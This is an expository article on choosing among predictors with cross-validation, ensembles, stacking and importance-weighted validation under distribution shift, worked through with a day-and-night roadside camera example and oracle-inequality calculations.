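# Ensembles and cross-validation for choosing among predictors under distribution shift

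## Candidate predictors, cross-validation, ensembles and distribution shift

Cross-validation and ensembles are two standard ways to get one prediction from several trained models. Cross-validation scores each model on data it was not trained on, so that the user can keep the best one. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. Both methods usually rely on the available data being similar to the cases where the prediction will be used. If the data and those cases differ, which is called distribution shift, the model with the best test score may be the wrong one to use.

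Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. Someone choosing among five such models for use in Maryland would have their West Virginia scores to go by, and would have to decide how far to trust them.

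### Predictors, loss and risk

A predictor is a function f that takes a description of a case, the input x, and returns a guess f(x) about an outcome y. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how wrong the guess is. For numerical outcomes the usual choice is squared error, (y − f(x))². For classification the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a predictor is its average loss over a stated distribution P of cases:

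R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The subscript matters because the same predictor has different risks in West Virginia and Maryland. The source is the distribution that the available labelled data (data with known outcomes) come from, and the target is the distribution the predictor is used on. The user wants a low target risk but can usually estimate only the source risk.

Because P is unknown, a predictor's risk has to be estimated from its average loss on a sample. For a predictor fixed in advance, Kimura and Hino (2024) show in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that this average is an unbiased estimate of the risk on the distribution that produced the sample. A predictor fitted to the same sample has adapted to chance features of the sample, so its average loss there is too low as an estimate of its risk. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation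 procedures for model selection*, trace this observation, and the practice of holding data back because of it, to a 1931 psychology paper by Larson.

### Cross-validation in k folds

The simplest version, the hold-out, trains on one part of the data and scores on the rest. K-fold cross-validation repeats this so that every case is tested once. The example below uses 1,000 labelled cases, five folds and three candidate predictors.

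1. Shuffle the cases and divide them into five folds of 200.
2. Set one fold aside and train all three candidates on the other 800 cases.
3. Use the three fitted models to predict the 200 outcomes in the fold set aside, and write the predictions down.
4. Do the same for each of the other four folds, training afresh every time.
5. Line up the predictions in a table of 1,000 rows and three columns. Every entry is an out-of-fold prediction: the model that made it never saw that case in training.
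6. Average the loss down each column. The result is the candidate's cross-validated risk.

That takes fifteen rounds of training, after which the five fitted versions of each candidate are discarded. The procedure scores a way of training a model, and the model put into use is a new one trained on all 1,000 cases. Since each discarded version learned from only 800, the score tends to be a little pessimistic. More folds reduce this bias but require more computing. Arlot and Celisse report five to ten folds as the common recommendation, though they think other numbers sometimes do better. In *Practical considerations for specifying a super learner*, Phillips, van der Laan and colleagues (2022) use up to twenty folds or more when information is scarce, and they judge scarcity by more than the number of rows. For a yes-or-no outcome, they take the smaller of n and five times the count of the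 rarer answer, so 10,000 patients with 50 deaths count as 250.

Large neural networks take a lot of compute to train even once, so a single hold-out is common. In *Model soups*, for instance, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) held out about 2% of the training images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to choose among image classifiers. Scoring candidates on held-out data from the source is called source validation, whether it uses one split or many.

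The shuffle in step 1 divides the data at random, so a held-out fold resembles the training folds. Using that fold to stand in for new cases assumes that they come from the same distribution. Shuffling can cause problems even within the source. If one patient contributes ten measurements, a random division will scatter them over training and test folds, so Phillips and colleagues put all the data from one patient in the same fold.

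### From several candidates to one prediction

The obvious way to use the table of out-of-fold predictions is to select the candidate with the lowest cross-validated risk, retrain it on all the data and discard the others. *The super learner for time-to-event outcomes* (2025), a tutorial on predicting survival times, describes the result as essentially a standard prediction model.

An ensemble combines the predictors' outputs instead of selecting one predictor. With equal weights, its prediction is the average of f₁(x), …, f_K(x), which requires no held-out data. An ensemble of classifiers can average either probabilities or logits, the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities. According to *BUMP* (2026), averaging probabilities suits models whose confidence is accurate, while averaging logits often gives sharper predictions.

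Stacking learns the weights from the out-of-fold table. Write Z_ik for candidate k's out-of-fold prediction of case i. Stacking with squared error looks for weights α_k, none negative and summing to 1, that minimise

Σ_i (y_i − Σ_k α_k Z_ik)²

and then retrains the candidates on all the data and combines them with those weights. It has to use out-of-fold predictions, since a candidate that had merely memorised the training cases would otherwise look perfect and collect all the weight. Picking the winner is the special case in which one weight is 1. David Wolpert proposed stacking in 1992 and Leo Breiman added the non-negative weights in 1996. Since 2007, when a group around Mark van der Laan published a proof of its large-sample optimality, it has also gone by the name "super learner".

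In a small demonstration in *Super Learner* (Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez, 2026), three columns of predictions receive weights of 0.31, 0.50 and 0.20, even though the code fills all three with random numbers unrelated to the outcome. The text does not mention it, but the example shows that weights that must sum to 1 only divide the prediction among the candidates, and can look just as reasonable when no candidate is any good. One safeguard, which Phillips and colleagues recommend, is to add the stacked ensemble as another candidate and use cross-validation to compare it with its members.

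Weight averaging combines neural networks by averaging their parameters, also called weights, rather than their outputs. If k networks of the same design have parameters θ₁, …, θ_k, the merged network has parameters (θ₁ + … + θ_k)/k and runs as a single model. This equals averaging the outputs for predictors that are linear in their parameters, but not for neural networks, and the average of two good networks trained separately can be a bad one. The method works for networks that share a starting point. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained network, and such copies tend to end up in the same low-error region of parameter space. For networks without a shared start, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that first match up their internal units. Wortsman and colleagues also built a "greedy" version, which adds networks one at a time,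 best first, and keeps each only if held-out accuracy does not fall. The result is therefore at least as accurate as the best single network on the held-out data, which are source data.

| Route to one prediction | What it combines | Use of held-out data | Models to run per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the winner | nothing | to choose the candidate | 1 |
| Equal-weight ensemble | outputs | none | all k |
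| Stacking | outputs | to learn the weights | those with non-zero weight |
| Weight averaging | parameters | none, or to choose members | 1 |

### Three kinds of shift

The joint probability of an input x and an outcome y can be written as p(x)·p(y|x), the frequency of the input times the probability of the outcome given that input, or as p(y)·p(x|y), the frequency of the outcome times the probability of the input given that outcome. The usual kinds of distribution shift differ in which of these factors changes.

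Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images are darker, but pedestrians are still labelled as pedestrians.

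Under label shift, the frequency of each outcome changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. *Survival Inference with Label-Shifted, Label-Censored Source Data and Unlabeled Target Data* (2025) gives the example of pneumonia. Prevention makes the disease rarer, but people who catch it have much the same white blood cell counts as before.

Conditional shift is a change in p(y|x). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the example of soft drink names in the United States, which vary by region. A model trained in one region will give the same drink the wrong name in another.

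These categories overlap. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If one person in ten has the disease, a patient with the symptom has it with probability 0.47. If one in a hundred has it, that probability falls to 0.07. This is label shift, because only the prevalence has changed, but the probability of the outcome given the input has changed too. Label shift is still a useful separate category because this change can be calculated from the new prevalence, whereas a conditional shift in general follows no such rule.

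Real shifts also combine changes in the inputs with changes in the input–outcome relation, and the two need not grow together. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark on predicting exchanges between ecosystems and the atmosphere, measures the two changes separately and finds that they give different rankings of its scenarios. For evapotranspiration, the change in the input–outcome relation was large when models had to predict for new periods or new temperatures, and smaller for new places.

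### Inside and outside the source

How much can be learned about the target from source data depends on overlap, which means that every input that can occur in the target also has some chance of occurring in the source. With overlap, the source holds at least a few relevant cases, and a user can count them more heavily. This is called importance weighting, and a case's weight is how many times as common its input is in the target as in the source. Without overlap, some target inputs have no source cases to weight. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had blood from patients and collected healthy samples from students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones or exercise, and no later correction could have recovered what a healthy older man's blood looks like.

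Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the source distribution does not determine p(y|x) for inputs that never occur in the source, so there is no definite answer to whether p(y|x) has changed at those inputs. They instead compare outcomes at neighbouring source and target inputs.

Many inputs fall between these two situations, because they are possible in the source but so rare that a finite sample contains hardly any. Cai and colleagues therefore split a drop in performance into three parts. The first comes from hard cases that the source contains but the target has more of, the second from a changed relation between inputs and outcome on inputs common to both, and the third from inputs that were rare or absent in training. The remedies are, respectively, to reweight the West Virginia data, to collect new labels or new variables in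 Maryland, and to survey the groups that the West Virginia data barely covered.

### What the user may know about the target

Sometimes a model has to be ready before anyone has seen the place where it will be used. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, study this problem when labelled data come from several environments, such as several hospitals. The user can score the candidates on held-out cases pooled from all the environments, or leave out one whole environment at a time and score them on that. Leaving out whole hospitals comes closer to the real problem, provided the next hospital is drawn in the same way as the known ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz insist that some such assumption is unavoidable, and that a learning method without a stated way of choosing its settings is incomplete.

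A user with unlabelled inputs from the target, such as a month of unannotated images, can see how the input frequencies have changed, but not whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight while the images look exactly as they did before.

A few labelled target cases are enough to score the candidates on the target distribution, though noisily. Cai and colleagues envisage this situation for Maryland, with enough labels to evaluate a model but too few to train one. When labels are plentiful, choosing the candidate with the best score on labelled target data is called oracle selection. Researchers use it as a yardstick rather than a practical method, since users in the field rarely have such data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit each method to twenty queries of the target data, and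 even so do not accept the results as a valid benchmark.

In forecasting, outcomes arrive only after the predictions have been used. A trader predicts tomorrow's price, acts on the prediction and learns at tomorrow's close how accurate it was. That score can help choose the predictor for the next forecast, as long as the target distribution has not shifted again.

### An example by day and by night

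Suppose a model estimates the number of cars in images from a roadside camera, with squared error as the loss. The labelled source images are 90% day and 10% night, but the target images will be 30% day and 70% night. Predictor A is excellent by day and poor at night, while predictor B is mediocre at both times. Each predictor's error on day images is the same in source and target, as is its error on night images, so this is covariate shift with overlap, about the mildest kind of distribution shift.

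| | Error by day | Error at night | Source risk | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Predictor B | 2.5 | 3 | 2.55 | 2.85 |

The source risk of A is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, and that of B is 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.55, so cross-validation on the labelled images will select A. In use, A has a risk of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.6, more than twice B's 2.85, so oracle selection would have chosen B. The risk of an average of the two depends on their diversity, meaning how much their predictions disagree, which cannot be determined from the four error figures.

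A is better when night images make up less than a fifth of the total, and B is better when they make up more. They make up a tenth of the source images. Collecting more images from the source would not help, because the estimates would converge to 1.8 and 2.55 and the user would choose A with more confidence.

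## What is proved when the deployment data resemble the validation data

If the roadside camera kept recording nine day images for every night image, A would be the better predictor to choose, and cross-validation would pick it more reliably as the user held out more images. Statisticians have proved a general version of this for any number of candidates, assuming that the deployment cases and the validation cases are independent draws from one distribution.

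### The oracle inequality

Some risk is unavoidable, because outcomes vary even among cases with identical inputs. For squared error, the best possible predictor returns the average outcome at each input. A predictor's excess risk is its risk minus the risk of the best possible predictor.

The oracle, in these theorems, is whichever candidate has the lowest true risk. It is a different thing from oracle selection, which uses labelled target data: identifying this oracle would take exact knowledge of the source distribution, which nobody has. An oracle inequality compares the candidate that cross-validation selects with the oracle. Dudoit and van der Laan (2003), in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validated Risk Estimation in Estimator Selection and Performance Assessment*, proved the following one for squared error, extending a textbook result for a single split:

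E[excess risk of the selected candidate] ≤ (1 + 2δ) · E[excess risk of the oracle] + 2C · (1 + log K)/(np)

Here K is the number of candidates, n the number of labelled cases and p the share held out in each split, so np is the number of cases in one held-out fold. The logarithm is natural, and E averages over the data sets the user might have drawn. The constant is

C = 2(1 + δ)²(M1/3 + M2/δ), with M1 = 8M² and M2 = 16M²,

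provided that all outcomes and predictions lie between −M and M.

The inequality holds for every positive δ at once, so the reader can choose δ without changing the procedure. A small δ brings the factor in front of the oracle's excess risk close to 1 but increases C through the term M2/δ.

The second term, the remainder, shrinks like log K/n when the held-out share stays fixed. Van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007), in *Super Learner*, distinguish two cases. Usually every candidate's excess risk falls more slowly than the remainder, and then the selected candidate does as well as the oracle in the limit. If one candidate is a simple parametric model that contains the truth, its excess risk falls like 1/n, and the selected candidate achieves the slightly slower rate log n/n.

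If all the candidates are poor, the inequality only ensures that the selected one is not much worse than the best of them. The user cannot check how poor it is by computing the excess risk. Dudoit and van der Laan cite a proof by Luc Devroye and colleagues that no method can estimate the lowest achievable risk with a guaranteed rate of convergence.

Both sides of the inequality also refer to candidates trained on n(1 − p) cases, whereas the user will normally retrain the winner on all n. Under further conditions, a corollary removes this difference in the limit if p shrinks towards zero slowly enough for np to keep growing. The inequality also covers leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one case at a time, but np is then always 1, so the remainder never shrinks and the results in the limit do not apply. Leave-one-out needs other arguments, such as those based on stability, meaning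 that changing one training case barely changes the fitted predictor. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) reviews that approach.

### Why a large library of candidates costs little

The winner has, by definition, a held-out score at least as good as the oracle's. It can therefore be much worse than the oracle only if the held-out cases made the winner look better, or the oracle look worse, than it really is. For a single candidate, the proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to be from its mean. The chance that the held-out cases understate a candidate's excess risk by at least s plus an amount proportional to that excess risk is at most exp(−np·s/C).

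With K candidates, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most K times as large. The bound K·exp(−np·s/C) equals 1 at the margin s = C·log K/(np) and shrinks exponentially as s increases further. Multiplying the number of candidates by m therefore adds only C·log m/(np) to the margin. Going from 20 candidates to 2,000 raises 1 + log K from 4.0 to 8.6, which slightly more than doubles the remainder.

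With squared error, the remainder is divided by np rather than √(np) because a candidate's excess loss varies less from case to case the closer the candidate is to the ideal predictor. The excess loss of a near-ideal candidate can therefore be estimated precisely. For general losses, Dudoit and van der Laan obtain only log K/√(np), so making the remainder ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many held-out cases. For classification with 0–1 loss, the rate lies between these two. *Oracle Inequalities for Multi-fold Cross Validation* (van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan, 2006) shows that it depends on how many inputs make the two classes almost equally likely. If there are no such inputs, the remainder is again divided by np.

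The remainder can be large even though it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Someone who tries every subset of D input variables has 2^D candidates, whose logarithm grows in proportion to D. Van der Vaart and colleagues note that their remainder is useless in one such case. They call it potentially "pessimistic" because the proof ignores any similarity between candidates, so 2,000 near-copies of one model count as 2,000 separate candidates.

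### The remainder in numbers

Take 20 candidates and 1,000 labelled cases, with a tenth held out, and set δ = 1. Then

C = 2 · 4 · (8/3 + 16) · M² ≈ 149.3M²

and the remainder is 2 · 149.3M² · 3.996/100 ≈ 11.9M². No candidate can have an excess risk above 4M², because two numbers between −M and M differ by at most 2M. Someone who ignored the data and always predicted 0 would have a risk of at most M². The inequality is true here and rules nothing out.

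Even with the best choice of δ, about 0.79, the remainder is 11.7M². *Conditional Super Learner* (Valdes, Interian and colleagues, 2021) quotes a version with remainder C·log K/(np), which is about 4.5M² with the same constants. Both remainders exceed the largest possible excess risk, so for a problem of this size the theorem gives a rate but no useful numerical bound.

| Held-out cases per split (np) | Remainder, 20 candidates | Remainder, 2,000 candidates |
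|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.9M² | 25.7M² |
| 1,000 | 1.19M² | 2.57M² |
| 10,000 | 0.119M² | 0.257M² |
| 100,000 | 0.012M² | 0.026M² |

All these figures use δ = 1, which allows the selected candidate's excess risk to be up to three times the oracle's, plus the remainder. With δ = 0.1 that factor drops to 1.2, but the remainder for 20 candidates and 100 held-out cases rises to 31.5M².

Cross-validation usually does far better than this bound, which must hold even for the least favourable distribution and library. In the roadside example the source risks of A and B are 1.8 and 2.55, a gap of 0.75. Suppose the difference between their squared errors on a single image has a standard deviation of 5. With 100 held-out images, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.5, and the user picks B by mistake about 7% of the time, which raises the risk by 0.05 on average. With 1,000 images, the standard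 error is 0.16 and the mistake almost never happens. This kind of calculation is more informative about a particular choice than the theorem is, but it needs an estimate of the standard deviation and gets harder with many candidates.

### Why an average can beat its best member

So far the user has kept one candidate. The case for combining several starts from an identity that Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in 1995, now known as the ambiguity decomposition. Let f̄ = Σ w_k f_k be a weighted average of predictors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. For any one case with outcome y, write each member's error as (f_k − f̄) + (f̄ − y) and square it:

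Σ w_k (f_k − y)² = Σ w_k (f_k − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)² + 2(f̄ − y) Σ w_k (f_k − f̄)

The last sum is zero, because the members' deviations from their own weighted average cancel. Rearranging gives

(f̄ − y)² = Σ w_k (f_k − y)² − Σ w_k (f_k − f̄)²

The squared error of a weighted average of the members' predictions equals the members' weighted mean squared error minus their diversity, which is the weighted mean squared distance of their predictions from the average. Diversity cannot be negative, so the average's squared error never exceeds the members' weighted mean, though it can exceed the best member's. Diversity does not depend on the outcome y, so the user can measure it without labels.

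In the roadside example, the members' mean risk on the source is (1.8 + 2.55)/2 = 2.175. An equal average of A and B beats A alone if its diversity exceeds 2.175 − 1.8 = 0.375. How large the diversity is depends on how the two predictors' errors move together:

| On source images | Day risk | Night risk | Source risk | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 9 | 1.8 | – |
| Equal average, errors uncorrelated | 0.875 | 3 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
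| Equal average, errors perfectly correlated | 1.67 | 5.60 | 2.06 | 0.12 |

When the two predictors' errors are uncorrelated, the risk of their average is a quarter of the sum of their risks, both within the daytime data and within the nighttime data. When the errors are perfectly correlated, both predictors always miss in the same direction, and the average's error lies between theirs. If the correlation is the same by day and at night, the break-even correlation is about 0.73.

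In practice, candidate predictors seldom have uncorrelated errors, because they learn from the same cases and randomness in the outcome affects them all equally. Suppose two hospital models predict the length of a patient's stay, and the patient unexpectedly catches an infection. The extra days shift both models' errors by the same amount, and averaging the predictions cannot remove that part of the error.

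The identity is special to squared error. For other convex losses, such as the logarithmic loss on predicted probabilities, the loss of the averaged prediction is still no greater than the mean loss of its members. Under 0–1 loss, however, a majority vote can be less accurate than its members are on average. If three classifiers answer a yes-or-no question and each is right on a different third of the cases, each has an accuracy of 33%, but their majority vote is always wrong.

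### Stacking and its guarantee

Equal weights don't account for A being better than B on the source. Stacking learns the weights, and with uncorrelated errors it would give A a weight of 0.59 and reach a source risk of 1.06. If the errors were perfectly correlated, it would give A all the weight, and the risk would be 1.8. Apart from the noise in estimating the weights, stacking does at least as well on the source as picking the better predictor, since it can give that predictor all the weight.

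Breiman's rule that no weight may be negative keeps the weights stable. Candidate predictors of the same outcome are strongly correlated, so unrestricted regression on them tends to produce large weights of opposite sign that vary widely from sample to sample.

A simple example shows how much it matters to fit the weights to held-out predictions. Suppose the inputs are unrelated to the outcome, which is a constant plus noise with variance 1. Candidate 1 always predicts the constant. Candidate 2 predicts the outcome of the most similar training case. Stacking gives candidate 2 a weight of α.

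- On the training cases, the most similar case is the case itself, so candidate 2 makes no errors. The combination's mean squared error is (1 − α)², which is smallest at α = 1.
- On held-out cases, candidate 2 repeats another case's noise. The error is 1 + α², which is smallest at α = 0.

Fitting the weights on training predictions would thus put all the weight on the useless candidate and double the risk, from 1 to 2. Van der Vaart and colleagues attribute the general problem to using the data twice, because each case enters the loss both as the outcome to predict and implicitly through the fitted predictor.

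The name "super learner" at first meant only the cross-validation selector, which some authors now call the discrete super learner. In 2007, van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard extended it to weighted combinations of predictors by treating every possible set of weights as a candidate. They apply the oracle inequality to a finite grid of weights whose size grows no faster than some power of n. The selected combination then has excess risk at most 1 + δ times that of the best combination on the grid, plus a remainder proportional to V·log n/n for V folds.

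With five candidates and weights in steps of 0.01, the grid has about 4.6 million combinations. This raises 1 + log K from 2.6 for picking one of the five to 16.3, making the remainder about six times as large. That figure too is probably much too high, because most of the combinations are nearly identical. Still, there is a trade-off. Valdes and colleagues split the excess risk of a stacked predictor into the excess risk of the best combination available and the added risk from failing to find it. A richer family of combinations lowers the first and raises the second.

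Valdes and colleagues' own method uses a richer family of combinations than weighted averages, learning which candidate to trust in which region of the inputs. In the roadside example it could use A by day and B at night, for a source risk of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. That is better than A alone and slightly worse than the equal average with uncorrelated errors. Since no family of combinations is always best, they recommend running several and choosing among them with another round of cross-validation.

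The guarantee does not directly cover the software that most people run. Karim (2026), in *Three routes to one answer*, notes that the default in the R package SuperLearner first fits non-negative weights without constraining their sum, then divides them by their total. The resulting weights need not minimise the cross-validated risk among weights that sum to 1. The oracle inequality covers selection from a finite grid, and through ever finer grids it bears on the package's other option, which does minimise over weights that sum to 1. This is not evidence that the default performs badly.

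### The winner's score is too good

The oracle inequality bounds the true risk of the selected candidate, but that candidate's validation score tends to underestimate this risk. Each score is the true risk plus random error, and picking the lowest score favors candidates whose error happened to be negative.

The effect is easiest to see when the candidates are equally good. Suppose each classifier has a true error rate of 20% and the user scores them on 1,000 held-out cases. Each score has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If the scores were independent, the best of 20 would show an error rate of a little under 18% on average, the best of 100 about 17%, and the best of 1,000 about 16%. Choosing the best scorer does no harm, since all the candidates have the same risk, but the best of 1,000 would have an error rate of about 20% in use, not 16%, even without any distribution shift.

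With K candidates and roughly normal scores, this optimism is at most about √(2 log K) standard errors, so it grows slowly with K and shrinks with more held-out data. It is smaller when the candidates resemble one another, because chance in the held-out sample affects their scores in similar ways, and it is zero when they are identical.

Stacking has the same problem, since it chooses its weights to minimize cross-validated risk. Dudoit and van der Laan treat selection and assessment as separate tasks for this reason. The simplest remedy is to test the final choice once on additional labelled cases that played no part in making it. When data are too scarce for that, nested cross-validation repeats the entire procedure, including selection or stacking, inside each outer training set and scores the result on the held-out outer fold.

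### Computing cost

With 20 candidates, ten outer folds and ten inner folds, the inner loop of nested cross-validation alone requires 2,000 fits, against 200 for ordinary ten-fold cross-validation. None of the theorems above accounts for this computation. Going from 20 to 2,000 candidates roughly doubles a remainder term in the oracle inequality, but raises the number of fits for ten-fold cross-validation from 200 to 20,000.

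Van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard write that their weighted version achieves its gains with no extra computing time. They are comparing it with their earlier selector, which needs the same table of held-out predictions, and fitting a few weights to that table takes almost no time. But the user then has to retrain and run every candidate with a non-zero weight instead of only the winner. In the roadside example with uncorrelated errors, stacking lowers the source risk from 1.8 to 1.06 but requires running two models on every image. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a run and the value of a more accurate count, and the inequality includes neither.

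## What is proved when the deployment data differ

The oracle inequality still holds when the roadside camera moves to a darker road. It bounds how far the selected candidate's source risk can exceed the lowest source risk, but the user now incurs the target risk, which the inequality does not bound. A has the lowest source risk, but its target risk is 6.6, while B's is 2.85. A guarantee for the target requires either a result that holds for every case, whatever the mixture of cases, or an assumption that relates the target to the source.

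### What averaging still guarantees

The ambiguity decomposition holds for each image separately, so an ensemble average's squared error is at most the mean squared error of its members on any mixture of images, even under conditional shift. The same bound holds for other convex losses. Choosing one predictor by source validation has no such guarantee, because the best candidate on the source can be the worst on the target, as A is here.

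The guarantee compares the average with the members' mean, which in the example is (6.6 + 2.85)/2 = 4.725. The best member can still beat the average:

| Prediction | Source risk | Target risk |
|---|---|---|
| A alone (the choice of source validation) | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| B alone (the choice of oracle selection) | 2.55 | 2.85 |
| Equal average, errors uncorrelated | 1.09 | 2.36 |
| Weights tuned on the source, errors uncorrelated | 1.06 | 2.76 |
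| Equal average, errors perfectly correlated | 2.06 | 4.42 |
| Weights tuned on the source, errors perfectly correlated | 1.8 | 6.6 |

The equal average beats A on the target whatever the correlation between A's and B's errors, but it beats B only if that correlation is below about 0.24. On the source, the average beat the better member at any correlation below 0.73. One very bad member can also make the average much worse. If rain on the lens raised A's night error from 9 to 100, the average would have a night error of about 26 with uncorrelated errors, while B's would still be 3.

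Stacking loses its guarantee altogether. With uncorrelated errors, the weights tuned on the source put 0.59 on A, whereas the best weight for the target is 0.30, which would give a risk of 1.99. Equal weights do better than the tuned ones here only because 0.5 is closer to 0.30. On a road with only daytime images, the tuned weights would have the lower risk, 0.77 against 0.875. So the theory gives no general reason to prefer equal weights, although forecasters have often found them hard to beat.

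Diversity can be measured on unlabelled target images, and it is a lower bound on the members' mean risk, because the squared error of their average equals the mean risk minus the diversity and cannot be negative. With uncorrelated errors, the diversity of A and B is 1.09 on the source and 2.36 on the target. Their mean risk on the source was 2.175, so the user can conclude that it is higher on the target. The diversity does not show which member is responsible for the increase.

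### Importance-weighted cross-validation

To choose between A and B, the user needs an estimate of each one's target risk. Under covariate shift with overlap, source data can supply it. Let L(x) be a predictor's expected loss at input x. Covariate shift leaves L(x) unchanged, and so

R_T(f) = Σ_x p_T(x)·L(x) = Σ_x p_S(x)·w(x)·L(x) = E_S[w(X)·ℓ(f(X), Y)], with w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x).

The target risk is thus the source average of the loss multiplied by the importance weight w(x). In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) applied this to held-out losses. Their method trains a predictor on all folds but one, multiplies each loss on the remaining fold by its importance weight, and averages the results. They proved that the expected leave-one-out score equals the target risk of a predictor trained on n − 1 cases. The proof holds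 for any loss, model or training method, but assumes that the importance weights are finite and known.

In the example, the weights are 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 for a day image and 0.7/0.1 = 7 for a night image. The weighted risk of A is 0.9 × 1/3 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 × 9 = 6.6, and that of B is 0.75 + 2.1 = 2.85. These equal the risks on the deployment data, so the user picks B.

Sugiyama and colleagues tested the method on a small regression problem, fitting a straight line to a curve with the target at the edge of the source. They used cross-validation to decide how strongly to weight the training data. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation, 0.077 with the weighted version and 0.069 with oracle selection. The gain was much smaller on real data. On 14 recordings of brain signals from five people, the weighted version beat the ordinary one three times and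 tied eleven times. Each win was by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points on a test set of 112 signals, or about one signal.

The same idea works for label shift, with the ratio of outcome frequencies, p_T(y)/p_S(y), as the weight. If a disease affects one person in ten in the source but one in a hundred in the target, each sick person in the validation data gets a weight of 0.1 and each healthy person a weight of 1.1. For cases where the target frequency is unknown, Kimura and Hino describe a method by Zachary Lipton and colleagues that estimates it without target labels. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people in the source. If it flags 10.7% of people in the target, the prevalence p there must satisfy 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.107, which gives p = 0.01.

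Weights for covariate shift are easy to find when, as in the camera example, a clock is enough to sort unlabelled target images into day and night. With many input variables, the user has to estimate a ratio of two high-dimensional densities. According to Kimura and Hino, these estimates get much worse when the two distributions are far apart, which is when the user most needs them.

A model that fits the true relation everywhere is right under any mixture of inputs, so a flexible enough model might make all this unnecessary. Feng, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*, proved a version of this for kernel methods, which predict from the outcomes of similar training cases. If no weight exceeds a fixed bound, unweighted training attains the best possible rate of convergence, apart from a logarithmic factor. If only the average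 squared weight is bounded, unweighted training falls short of that rate, but training with capped weights attains it. These results concern training, and the user still has to choose how flexible the model should be. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (2008) points out that the ordinary cross-validation score for making that choice is heavily biased under covariate shift.

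### How weighting inflates the variance

The weighted score is right on average, but it depends mostly on a few cases. About 20 of the 200 validation images are night images, and they carry 140 of the 200 units of weight. By a common rule of thumb, the effective number of cases is (Σw)²/Σw², which here is 200²/1,000 = 40.

The 5 in that fraction is the mean squared weight on the source. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that it equals a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order two:

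d₂ = E_S[w²] = Σ_x p_T(x)²/p_S(x)

The variance of the weights is d₂ − 1. For K fixed candidates, a loss between 0 and 1 and weights no larger than W, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate satisfies

R_T(f) ≤ weighted score + 2W·log(K/δ)/(3n) + √(2d₂·log(K/δ)/n)

With 20 candidates, 200 validation cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.27 without shift, where W and d₂ are both 1. With the camera's weights it is 0.69, most of the range of the loss, and bringing it down to 0.08 takes 10,000 cases. Cortes and colleagues also show that, if one candidate is always wrong, there is a small fixed probability that some candidate's score differs from its true risk by at least √((d₂ − 1)/(4n)), so the dependence on d₂ is not merely an artefact of the proof.

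As with the oracle inequality, choosing between two particular candidates can be much easier than the bound implies. Suppose again that the difference between the squared errors of A and B has a standard deviation of 5 on source images, with the same scatter by day as at night. With 200 weighted images, the estimated gap between them has a standard error of about 1.1, three times what it would be without weights. The true gap on the target is 3.75, so the user picks B almost every time.

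The divergence d₂ can grow very fast with the size of the shift and the number of input variables. For two normal distributions with equal spread whose means lie Δ standard deviations apart, d₂ is exp(Δ²), which is 2.7 for a shift of one standard deviation and 55 for a shift of two. When input variables are independent, their divergences multiply. If a hundred such variables each shift by half a standard deviation, which would be barely visible in any one of them, d₂ is exp(25), or about 70 billion. This is one reason to compute weights on a few learned features instead of the raw inputs.

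d₂ can also be infinite. If source and target are normal with different spreads, it is finite only when the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues tested weighted training on both sides of this threshold. The classifier learned quickly at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training cases, because a few extreme points with very large weights dominated the result.

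Users can reduce this variance by shrinking the weights, which adds some bias. Kimura and Hino list two common ways to shrink weights in training, and both also work in validation. One raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. The other divides p_T by a mixture of p_S and p_T, so that no weight can exceed a fixed limit. With an equal mixture, the camera's weights become 0.5 and 1.75 instead of 1/3 and 7, and the effective number of cases rises from 40 to 147. The scores of A and B become 2.03 and 1.65, which are poor estimates of 6.6 and 2.85 but still put B first. Selection can tolerate more bias than risk estimation because it needs only the right order.

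### Skewed scores and a correction

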